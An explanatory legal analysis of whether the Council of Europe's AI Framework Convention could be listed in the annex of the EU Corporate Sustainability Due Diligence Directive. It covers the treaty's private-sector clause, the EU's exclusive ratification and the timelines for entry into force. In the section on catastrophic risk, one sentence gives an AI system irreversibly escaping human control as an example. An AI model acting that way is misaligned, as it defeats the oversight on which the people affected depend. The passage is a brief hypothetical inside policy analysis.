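# Could the Council of Europe's AI treaty be added to the annex of the EU due diligence directive, and what would that do about catastrophic risk?

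## The directive, its annex and the treaty

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), requires very large companies to look for harms to people and the environment, in their own business and among their business partners, and to act on what they find. Its annex lists rights, prohibitions and international treaties, and the duties cover only harms that trace back to that list.

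In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty is not in the directive's annex. If it were, large AI developers might have to check their systems against it, much as a clothing brand checks its suppliers for child labour. This is far from certain, because it depends on who can change the annex, what the treaty requires of private companies, and which AI developers the directive covers.

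### What due diligence means

In business, "due diligence" usually means the inspection a buyer makes before a purchase to protect itself. In the directive, it concerns harm the company does to others. This sense comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard. The Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments* explains that, under the Principles, businesses should adopt a human rights policy, run a process to identify, prevent and address harm to those rights, and have a way of remedying harm.

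Article 5 of the directive turns this into a sequence of legal duties. A company must write due diligence into its policies and risk management. It must then use reasonably available information to map the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and study those areas in depth. If it cannot deal with every harm at once, it ranks them by severity and likelihood and addresses the highest-ranked first. It must take "appropriate measures" to prevent or reduce harms that may happen and to end those already happening, and it must provide a remedy for actual harm. It must also consult the people affected, run a complaints channel, check whether its measures work and report publicly.

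Suppose a manufacturer depends on a component whose supplier employs children. The manufacturer would seek a contractual promise from the supplier to stop, check that the supplier keeps it, and perhaps change its own purchasing if low prices or short deadlines are part of the cause. If all that fails, it must suspend the relationship where its contract allows, unless suspension would clearly do more harm than the child labour. National supervisory authorities can investigate, give orders and impose fines.

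The due diligence directive imposes a duty of effort, so a company that does everything the law requires but still misses a harm faces no penalty under the directive for it. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which amended the original law, states this explicitly in its recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law). This allowance seems sensible for factory conditions but harder to accept for a harm that can happen only once.

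### History and dates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the directive in February 2022. After two years of negotiation, it passed into law on 24 May 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026); its official date is 13 June 2024. Less than a year later, on 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed a package of cuts known as Omnibus I. A short directive of April 2025 postponed the original deadlines, and the negotiators reached a deal on the substance that December. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the European Parliament approved the text on 16 December 2025, the member states' ministers approved it on 24 February 2026, and it entered into force on 18 March.

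The 2026 revision limited the directive to much larger companies, repealed the duty to draw up a climate transition plan, and capped fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also deleted the rule that every member state must let victims sue for breaches of due diligence. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, points out that states may still provide for such liability and argues that they should. Where national law makes a company liable, the directive still guarantees full compensation.

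Under recital 36 of the amending directive, the aim is to harmonise national rules on general due diligence and on liability for it, not to provide a comprehensive framework for human rights in companies' operations. Specific laws on matters such as product safety fall outside that harmonisation. The recital is therefore an obstacle to using the directive as a general-purpose safety law for AI.

The Commission must publish guidelines by 26 July 2027. Member states must write the directive into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply it from 26 July 2029, with public reporting for financial years starting in 2030 or later. So in December 2026 no company has to carry out due diligence under the directive yet.

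Political pressure over the directive has continued. In August, *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (Abdulla, 2026) reported that the United States was pressing for an even narrower law. In November, American business groups called the directive a threat to the American economy and US sovereignty in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026). On the other side, Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) records a July submission to the Commission meant to keep the coming guidelines strong.

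### What the annex contains

The annex has two parts. Part I deals with human rights, and its first section lists 16 rights and prohibitions (the "listed rights"). They include the right to life, the prohibition of torture, the right to liberty and security, privacy, and freedom of thought. About half concern work: fair wages, child labour, forced labour, trade unions, and equal treatment. The last two concern environmental damage that hurts people and the taking of land that people depend on for a living.

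The second section of Part I names whole treaties, the "listed instruments". Three are United Nations treaties: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, a companion covenant of the same year on economic, social and cultural rights, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The other eight are conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for labour standards, one of them listed with a later protocol. These treaties define the rights listed in the first section. The right to life, for example, has the meaning given in Article 6(1) of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the "residual clause", the directive can also cover a right that one of the treaties protects but the first section leaves out, if three extra conditions are met. One is that the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

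Part II contains 16 environmental points, each based on a treaty about a subject such as trade in endangered species, mercury, persistent chemicals, hazardous waste or pollution from ships.

Treaties bind states, so the annex borrows their content and EU law makes it binding on companies. The German Environment Agency's *Internationale Abkommen in der EU-Lieferkettenrichtlinie* (2024) accordingly treats the references as a simplified drafting technique. Borrowing works well when a treaty contains something a company can violate, such as a ban on forced labour. It works much less well when the treaty instructs governments to adopt suitable measures, and that difference will matter a good deal for the AI treaty.

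Nothing in the annex concerns AI or any other digital technology. The closest entry is the Cartagena Protocol on living modified organisms, which appears in the first environmental point. The annex also names no Council of Europe treaty, not even the European Convention on Human Rights. Comments from 2022, held by the Council of the European Union, include a question to the drafters about why they left that convention out.

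No single principle explains which treaties the annex lists. In *Dividing the Indivisible*, an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Nele Meyer and Christopher Patz call the selection the result of a political compromise and regret the absence of, among others, the UN conventions on discrimination against women and on migrant workers. The article *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* also describes the rationale for some entries as hard to understand. Even ratification by the EU and all 27 member states does not guarantee a treaty's place. The UN disability convention had been ratified by all of them, and the Commission's original proposal listed it with the Parliament's support. The negotiators removed it and left a mention in a recital, as the European Disability Forum complained in its *Open letter*.

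### The treaty and the body behind it

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all 27 members of the EU and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. It has no part in making EU law. It is often confused with the Council of the European Union, the EU institution where national ministers vote on legislation. In EU texts, "the Council" nearly always means the EU institution.

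The Council of Europe announced in May 2024 that the AI convention was the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and that countries outside Europe could join. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties commit to keeping activities across the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As a framework convention, it sets general principles and leaves much of the detail to each party or to later agreements.

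A state normally takes on such a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, not by signing it. Signing shows that the state supports the text and intends to go further, and in the meantime it should not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. When the state later ratifies, it formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. For this treaty, a state completes ratification by depositing a document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The treaty itself treats signing and ratifying as separate steps, since it lets each party declare how it will deal with private companies either when it signs or when it deposits its ratification.

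The EU calls its own decision to be bound by a treaty "conclusion", and this step is also separate from signature, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) illustrates. The EU ratified the AI treaty in May 2026. However, the directive allows the Commission to add only treaties "ratified by all Member States", and ratification by the EU is not obviously the same thing.

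### Delegated acts

The Parliament and the Council of the European Union normally change an EU law together, on a proposal from the Commission. The 2026 cuts followed this procedure and took a year from proposal to adoption. A shorter route is a delegated act, which the Commission can adopt if a law empowers it to amend or supplement that law's non-essential parts. The Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act, but they do not have to negotiate its text.

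The directive empowers the Commission to change the annex by delegated act, so whether a treaty can be added is a legal question and not only a matter of lobbying for a new law. A delegated act that exceeds the terms of that power can be challenged before the EU's Court of Justice.

### The AI Act and catastrophic risk

The EU already has a general law on AI systems and models, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk, and places separate duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Listing the treaty would help only if it added to what the AI Act already requires.

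The gain of most interest here concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or of irreversible harm to a whole society or to humanity. Examples would be an AI system that helps someone make and release a lethal pathogen, or one that irreversibly escapes human control.

The directive has no such category. Its closest term is "severe adverse impact", whose definition includes the number of people affected and whether anyone can undo the damage. But severity only helps to rank harms that already qualify under the annex. Mass death could clearly qualify under the right to life. A permanent loss of human control that killed nobody would have to qualify under some other listed right, and it is far from clear which.

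*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), which is meant to address catastrophes, recommended human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system. The questions it suggests include how a system affects free expression, religious practice, assembly and decent work. A developer could answer all of these well and still learn little about whether a model might help to start a pandemic.

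### Whether anyone has proposed it

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proposal to add the treaty to the annex. The nearest precedent is a joint statement from late 2022, before the treaty was adopted, on the sites of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2022) and Privacy International. In it, civil society organisations asked for a much longer list of rights and treaties, including those relevant to technology, giving freedom of expression as an example. National human rights institutions, through their global alliance GANHRI, wanted the directive to cover European human rights treaties in general. Meyer and Patz listed missing instruments on Verfassungsblog two weeks after the Council of Europe adopted the AI treaty, but did not include it.

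Existing work on the directive and AI addresses other questions. BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* examines whether a company that complies with the AI Act has thereby met its due diligence duties. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) discusses how the directive bears on AI's environmental footprint. The OECD's database of AI policies has listed the directive since July 2026, under the title *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). People therefore do regard the directive as relevant to AI, but nobody seems to have proposed adding the AI treaty to its annex.

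The listing is therefore a possibility to examine, with no campaign or draft behind it. May the treaty be added to the annex, and if so, by whom? What legal effect would the entry have on a company that builds AI? Would it reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to justify the effort?

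## What the treaty asks of states, and how it treats private companies

The treaty places duties on its parties, which are states or the EU, and none on companies. Most of its substantive articles open with "Each Party shall". Under Article 15, for example, each party must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. If a company's chatbot is presented as a person, the company does not breach the treaty, though the state may by failing to act. The company is liable only if that state has a law against such chatbots.

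The duties on states are loose. The treaty usually requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, "maintain" allows a party to rely on laws it already has. Measures can also be guidance, internal procedures, court rulings or industry agreements that support self-regulation. Qualifiers such as "seek to ensure" and "as appropriate" weaken some articles further. The drafters wanted parties to apply existing human rights to AI and did not intend to create new ones. This leaves open whether Articles 4 and 7 to 15 contain any right that a company could violate.

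Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's scope through its published drafts. The versions of June 2022 and early 2023 covered AI activities by both public and private actors. They defined an "AI provider" and an "AI user", and they gave an "AI subject" rights such as access to records and human review. In July 2023 the drafters dropped these terms, along with the direct regulation of companies and nearly all the individual rights.

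The treaty is also a framework convention, a form suited to broad principles. The committee that studied the idea in 2020 saw a case for such principles because detailed duties might be premature, states would more readily accept general ones, and rigid rules might hold back innovation. Abstract obligations give a company very little to follow until a state turns them into law, though Stoyanova argues that they are not necessarily weak.

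### Public authorities, contractors and everyone else

Article 3(1) divides AI activities according to who carries them out. Under point (a), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. The explanatory report defines "public authority" broadly to include bodies from municipalities up to supranational organizations, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. Point (a) also covers companies that provide public services or work under contract for an authority. If a city hires a company to run software that decides welfare claims, the state must apply the treaty to the company's work as it would to the city's own.

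Stoyanova compares this with the general international rules on state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the conduct of those to whom it delegates public powers and those who act under its direction or control. How far "acting on behalf" extends is still open to argument. A ministry's use of a commercial language model clearly falls under point (a), but it is less clear how much of the developer's earlier work on the model does.

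Most of a large developer's business, such as selling chatbot subscriptions to the public or model access to other businesses, is not work for the state, so it falls under point (b), the private-actor clause.

### The choice in the private-actor clause

The clause requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI activities in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, which is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also file a declaration saying whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

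Chapters II to VI contain nearly all the treaty's substance. They cover general duties on human rights and democracy, principles such as transparency and accountability, remedies, risk management, and how parties put these into practice. A party that applies these chapters to private actors needs some measure on each subject for the private sector too. For example, if a bank's AI system significantly affected people's rights when it judged their creditworthiness, those people would need an authority they could complain to.

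A party that opts for other measures does not have to go through the chapters in this way. According to the explanatory report, such a party may not need new legislation and can use administrative or voluntary measures. A code of conduct that AI companies agree to follow could therefore count in principle. The drafters expected these parties' approaches to develop as their regulation of the private sector evolves.

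Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart because a party has wide freedom over the kind of measure it uses under either. This is persuasive about the form of the measures, but the choice of route still affects what they cover. A party that has promised to apply the chapters would struggle to justify having no remedy for people harmed by a company's system, while a party using "other measures" could more easily argue that it had dealt with the risk differently.

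Whether voluntary measures suffice is also in some doubt, because the permission to use them appears only in the explanatory report, which by its own terms is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova treats the report as an aid to interpretation, since the states negotiated it together with the treaty. This gives the report real weight, but the parties could still come to read the clause more strictly.

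### The declarations of Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe treaty by October 2026, but only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had filed a declaration under the clause. The others can wait until they ratify to file one.

Norway made its declaration on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. In a single sentence, it undertook to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It named no law and exempted no sector. On its face this is the broadest of the three commitments, because Norway would have to show measures for the private sector across all five chapters. However, a company in Norway can't learn from the declaration what it must do, because that depends on Norwegian law. Norway had not ratified the treaty by October 2026, so the commitment did not yet bind it.

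Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed on 15 May 2025. Its declaration mostly repeats the wording of the clause and names no measure. Ukraine has therefore promised little beyond what every party must do, which is to address the risks from private companies in a way consistent with the treaty's purpose. A second declaration excludes the territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains full control of it. Ukraine had also not ratified the treaty.

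When the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, it declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, as Norway will. Norway did not specify how, but the EU said it will do so through the AI Act and added that other EU law may also apply and contribute. What the treaty means for a company's business in the EU therefore depends mainly on the AI Act. If the AI Act fell short of the treaty, the EU would have to answer to the other parties, but the company would have no further obligations until the EU changed its law.

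The EU's wording is also narrower than Norway's in one respect. It refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU but does not mention developing them, although the treaty covers a system from the design stage. A model that a company has trained but not released or used is therefore hard to fit under the declaration, and the treaty separately excludes some research.

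The sentence about other EU law is the most useful part of the declaration for the annex. The due diligence directive is also EU law, so adding the treaty to its annex would be compatible with the declaration. But the EU could also meet its commitment without changing the directive.

### How the clause came about

The official record contains little about which government wanted what. Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat for the preparatory papers in 2025 and learned they were not public. Outsiders have to rely on published drafts, press reports and people who took part. One participant was Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians. She attended several plenary meetings but could not enter the drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the treaty.

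The main dispute was between the United States and the EU. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs it from interviews. American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI, including use by companies working for governments. The Biden administration could do little about private companies without Congress, which was still debating how to regulate AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. An early 2024 account by the law firm Akin Gump, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, adds Israel to the group and reports that these states threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

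The United States wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover a state's private companies only if that state chose to include them. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with a right to opt out. This suited the EU because the AI Act was going to regulate companies anyway. But the AI Act also made it easier for the EU to give way, since a weak treaty would not lower the standards for companies in Europe. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text.

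In the draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023, the question was still open, with three versions of the article on scope:

- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private companies, each party would only undertake to take "appropriate steps".
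- Option C started from the same general coverage as Option A but set two speeds. Parties would have to take all appropriate measures for the public sector, including legislation, and address private-sector risks "progressively".

Even Option A would not have bound companies themselves, because the articles that followed it already placed their duties on "each Party", much as the final text does. Option A would have widened the range of activities that states had to regulate, but the treaty would still have been difficult to fit into a law about company conduct.

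Ævarsdóttir (2024) writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that negotiators added several opt-out proposals before the final plenary meeting in March 2024. The drafting group then produced the present clause at the very end, and the plenary had no time for a meaningful debate on it. She called the result rather "à la carte". She had preferred Option A but would have accepted an opt-out under strict conditions, because the treaty would then have covered private companies unless a state acted to exclude them.

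Every party to the treaty must address the risks that private companies create, but Chapters II to VI apply to those companies only if the party so decides. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won, and that the one concession to the Commission was requiring each party to state its choice. This is a fair description of Chapters II to VI but misleading for the clause as a whole, because under a pure opt-in a state that stayed silent would owe nothing in respect of private companies. Hoxtell's statement elsewhere that the treaty excludes private-sector applications therefore goes too far.

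Companies lobbied against binding rules, but not very hard. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter from three industry groups to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State. Contrary to the headline, the groups urged him not to support binding requirements for the private sector. They also warned against giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body. Hoxtell found that companies mostly held back in the negotiations themselves. They expected no new direct obligations from the treaty, and their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

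### The objections and the reply

Civil society groups wanted the treaty to treat the public and private sectors equally. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), whose signatories included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19, demanded this in March 2024, days before the final meeting. The signatories argued that leaving companies out would give them a blank check. A separate letter to Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, made what is perhaps the better argument. If parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could take an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards it was prepared to accept.

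The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe agreed with much of this a month later. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) calls the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole", given how many AI systems private entities develop and deploy. The Assembly also objected that individual declarations make the treaty's obligations hard to predict. It saw a conflict with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which states must already protect people against abuses by private actors.

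Other official bodies had similar worries. Ævarsdóttir records that the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions thought a separate approach for companies, with room for non-binding rules, would leave an important gap in protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, expected parties to apply the treaty differently because its wording was general.

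The Assembly nevertheless did not propose to rewrite the clause, because Ævarsdóttir considered it unrealistic to reopen negotiations on it. Instead, it called on member states to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors when they ratified. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that had followed the talks for almost five years, welcomed this. In *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, the group's European director asked the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, to take up the Assembly's recommendations. The Committee adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. Its articles include none of the amendments the Assembly had proposed on other points, such as national security and whistle-blowers.

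Defenders of the clause can reply that it is stricter than the word "loophole" suggests. A party must address the risks from private companies, and merely acknowledging them is not enough, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The clause also forbids a party to derogate from or limit its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 21 separately preserves existing rights. A state also cannot ratify the treaty and exclude the clause, because the treaty permits only one reservation, a narrow one for federal states.

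Stoyanova's analysis partly supports this reply. In her view, the treaty regulates private actors indirectly, much as the European Convention on Human Rights does. States take on positive obligations, meaning duties to act, and these include preventing harm by companies. On this reading, a government that knew a dangerous AI product was spreading and did nothing could be in breach, whichever option it had declared.

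This answers the claim that states may ignore private companies, but it does little to answer the complaint about predictability. One party might pass a strict statute and another might endorse a voluntary code, and both could claim to comply. The ban on derogating does not help much, since it protects existing obligations without adding to them. The critics have the stronger case on predictability, although the problem is smaller inside the EU, where the declaration points to one main law.

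### Supervision

The treaty's main supervisory body will be the Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives. It cannot start work until the treaty is in force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. By October 2026, only the EU had ratified it.

The Conference will have no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and whenever a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests a meeting. It can identify problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, though according to the explanatory report the parties should take them into account in good faith.

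Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and private companies. If Ukraine ratified with its present declaration, for example, it would have to explain what its "other appropriate measures" were. The reporting duty was part of the final compromise, and Ævarsdóttir regards it as compensation for the weaker treatment of the private sector. She would have preferred an explicit power to monitor compliance, but thinks the Conference can conduct a proper review with the powers it has.

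That depends on whether governments are willing to criticise one another. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so a single party could block demanding rules. Hoxtell expects the first countries that ratify to set the precedent for how much the reports disclose. As the first to ratify, the EU is well placed to push for detailed reports.

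Article 26 requires each party, whether a country or the EU, to have one or more oversight bodies that act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A party can give the task to existing authorities, and the explanatory report even allows for oversight functions inside government bodies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had wanted the treaty to guarantee these bodies the power to investigate and to act on complaints. The final text refers only to "necessary" powers, so a party has some room to decide what those are.

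Article 14 requires parties to give people an effective way to complain to the competent domestic authorities when AI activities violate their human rights. The treaty creates no international body that people could turn to if those authorities did nothing, and no court to settle disputes between parties. Parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, and the explanatory report confirms that they would have to agree on any procedure themselves.

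The due diligence directive is much stronger in this respect because national authorities enforce it against companies, which is a large part of the annex's appeal. But those authorities would still need a standard that fits a company's conduct, and the treaty sets standards for governments.

The European Court of Human Rights might still give the treaty some indirect force. The court cannot hear a claim based on the AI treaty, but as Stoyanova points out, it regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone harmed by a company's AI system could argue that their government had failed to protect them, and cite the treaty as evidence of what protection should involve. The case would be against the government, so a judgment would not bind the company.

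## How the EU became a party without its member states

The EU ratified the treaty without its member states because the AI Act already covered most of the same subjects. None of the 27 member states has signed the treaty, and under EU law none may join without the EU's permission.

### From signature to ratification

In August 2022 the Commission asked for permission to negotiate the treaty on the EU's behalf, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). National ministers, meeting in the Council of the European Union, approved signing it on 28 August 2024. The EU signed in Vilnius on 5 September.

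The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025, and at the end of July the ministers asked for the Parliament's consent. Under this procedure the Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but cannot amend it. Its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties jointly backed the treaty on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, who led the file, argued that ratification would anchor the AI Act in an internationally recognised framework. They declared input from only two lobbies, Apple and a Spanish digital industry association, which fits Hoxtell's finding that companies expected little from the treaty.

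The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its legislative record. On 21 April the ministers approved ratification in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026). They needed only a qualified majority, so no single government could have vetoed it. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May, twenty months after signing it, at a session of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

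### Exclusive external competence

The EU can conclude an international agreement only if its founding treaties give it the power. If an agreement also covers matters that the member states control, the EU and the states usually both join. Lawyers call this a "mixed" agreement, and each state has to ratify it under its own constitution. If the power belongs to the EU alone, the agreement is "EU only".

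Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the founding treaties, gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an international agreement where doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". For example, if the EU had set a single rule on AI systems and one member state then promised Japan and Canada something different, companies in that country would face two standards, and the rule would no longer be the same in all 27 countries. Member states therefore lose the right to make such promises individually.

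In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission relied on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, including one on broadcasters' rights and one on a treaty that gives blind people better access to books. It concluded from them that the EU can join an agreement without its member states if EU law overlaps with the agreement's subject or covers it to a large extent, even if the two sets of rules do not contradict each other.

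The Commission then compared the AI treaty with the AI Act. Both take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both cover public authorities and, at least in principle, private companies, and both leave out national security, military uses and much research. The AI Act contains more detailed versions of most of the treaty's principles, such as transparency, risk assessment and complaints to an authority, and in some places it goes further. Cepeda and Cunha noted that the AI Act explicitly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, while the treaty has no such explicit requirement.

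The ministers accepted this argument in recital 5 of their decision. They also cited other EU laws that cover parts of the treaty, including those on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product safety. They concluded that "only the Union should become a party" because the treaty and EU law coincide "to a large extent".

EU law does not cover everything in the treaty. Under Article 5, for instance, each party is to seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine the separation of powers or the independence of judges. EU rules on platforms and political advertising protect public debate, but they have much less to do with how a country organises its courts. The AI Act narrows the gap by regulating some uses of AI in the justice system. The Commission reads the case law as allowing exclusive competence despite a partial gap. If that reading is right,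 the argument for exclusive competence looks sound.

The treaty lets each party decide whether to include its national security activities. The EU cannot make that choice for its members, because national security remains each state's own responsibility. The ministers therefore told the Commission to take no position on the subject in the Conference of the Parties. With the member states outside the treaty, nobody can bring the French or German security services, for example, under it.

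The ministers also limited the precedent. Under recital 8, the EU must reassess who has the power to join any future agreement on AI or to accept any amendment to this one. An amendment that went well beyond existing EU law could therefore reopen the question of whether the EU can act without its member states.

The treaty allows EU member states to join. Article 30 opens it to every member of the Council of Europe, and Article 27 requires parties that belong to the EU to apply EU law in their relations with one another. A member state that signed now would meet the treaty's requirements but would breach EU law.

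Although the member states are not themselves parties to the treaty, Article 216(2) TFEU binds them to agreements that the EU concludes. They owe this obligation to the EU, not to Norway or Japan as parties to the treaty. The difficulty for the annex is whether being bound in this way could count as having ratified the treaty.

### The 27 votes

Because the EU has exclusive competence, its 27 member states might end up with one vote between them in the Conference of the Parties. The Conference will settle how its members vote in its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force. In recital 6, the ministers aim to obtain 27 votes for the EU, one for each member state, and the Commission would cast them all.

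If every current signatory became a party and each had one vote, the EU would have one vote out of 21, while Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino together would have three. If the EU instead had one vote for each of its 27 member states, it would have 27 out of 47, and under a simple majority rule the other 20 parties could never outvote it. They have reason to refuse this arrangement, or to ask for a voting rule that reduces the EU's advantage.

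The EU's request also departs from a common formula for allocating votes. Under the UN climate convention, for example, the EU casts as many votes as it has member states that are parties. That formula would give the EU no votes under the AI treaty, because none of its member states is a party.

The votes may not matter much, since the Conference's recommendations will not be binding. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers, where EU countries hold 27 of the 46 seats, and then acceptance by every party. The EU could therefore block any amendment by refusing to accept it, however many votes it has in the Conference. Having fewer votes would reduce only its influence over the recommendations, and it might accept a compromise on those.

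Under recital 6, if the EU fails to get its 27 votes "despite its best efforts", the Commission should propose that the EU empower the member states to join the treaty alongside it. The legal basis would be Article 2(1) TFEU, which lets states act in an area of exclusive EU competence if the EU authorises them. The EU would keep its exclusive competence.

The fallback is a weaker commitment than it may appear. The Commission wrote in its 2025 memorandum that it "will propose" the step, but the recital uses "should", and none of the decision's four articles mentions the step. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not normally create duties themselves. Nobody has defined when best efforts have failed, either. The rules of procedure need consensus, so the other parties cannot outvote the EU, and the talks could continue past the 12 months with each side blocking the other.

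In the meantime, each member state may send one representative to the Conference as part of the EU's delegation, and the ministers want the Council of the European Union involved in every position the EU takes there. This gives governments much of the practical benefit of membership, and so less reason to press for it.

### Ratifications so far

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the AI treaty, none of them an EU member state, and only the EU had ratified it. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second signatory to ratify on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The organisation's log for November records no further signatures or ratifications of the treaty.

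The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it, but only Bosnia and Herzegovina is a member. The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from members. The third could come from another member or from one of the five signatories outside the organisation: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

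The EU has made these numbers harder to reach by joining alone. Its 27 member states are no longer candidates, which leaves 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Fifteen of those have signed, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. The most likely candidates are therefore the 14 signatories in that group that have yet to ratify, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

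Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. Strictly speaking, even the EU becomes a party only then.

### When the member states could join

The path in recital 6 has several stages, and each can begin only when the one before it has ended. A deliberately optimistic timetable, which starts from December 2026 and allows the Conference its full year, looks like this:

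1. Three more signatories ratify before the end of December 2026, including two Council of Europe members. The treaty enters into force on 1 April 2027.
2. The Conference has until 1 April 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure. By that date it is clear that the EU will not get 27 votes.
3. The Commission immediately proposes to empower the member states. If this takes as long as the decision to ratify did, about ten and a half months, the EU adopts it in February 2029.
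4. All 27 states sign at once and start their national procedures. Bosnia and Herzegovina needed a little under eleven months from signature to ratification. At that speed, the last member state ratifies in January 2030, and the treaty binds it from May.

The Council of the European Union's decision used the word "accede" for this last stage, but the treaty allows accession only for countries outside the Council of Europe that did not help to draft it. EU member states would instead sign and ratify the treaty.

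If the other parties rejected the EU's request at the Conference's first meeting, in the spring or summer of 2027, the remaining steps in the timetable would come most of a year earlier. The last ratification might then come in the first half of 2029, just before companies must start to apply the due diligence directive that July.

Delay is much more likely. The first stage alone requires three ratifications in under four weeks, and the treaty has received two in 27 months. None of the states that signed alongside the EU in Vilnius has ratified yet. Permission to join would not oblige any member state to do so, and all 27 would be parties only once the slowest parliament had approved the treaty. A single government that lost interest or lost an election could hold up the whole sequence for years.

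The sequence also starts only if the EU fails to get its 27 votes. If it gets them, recital 6's reason for admitting the member states no longer applies, and they may never join.

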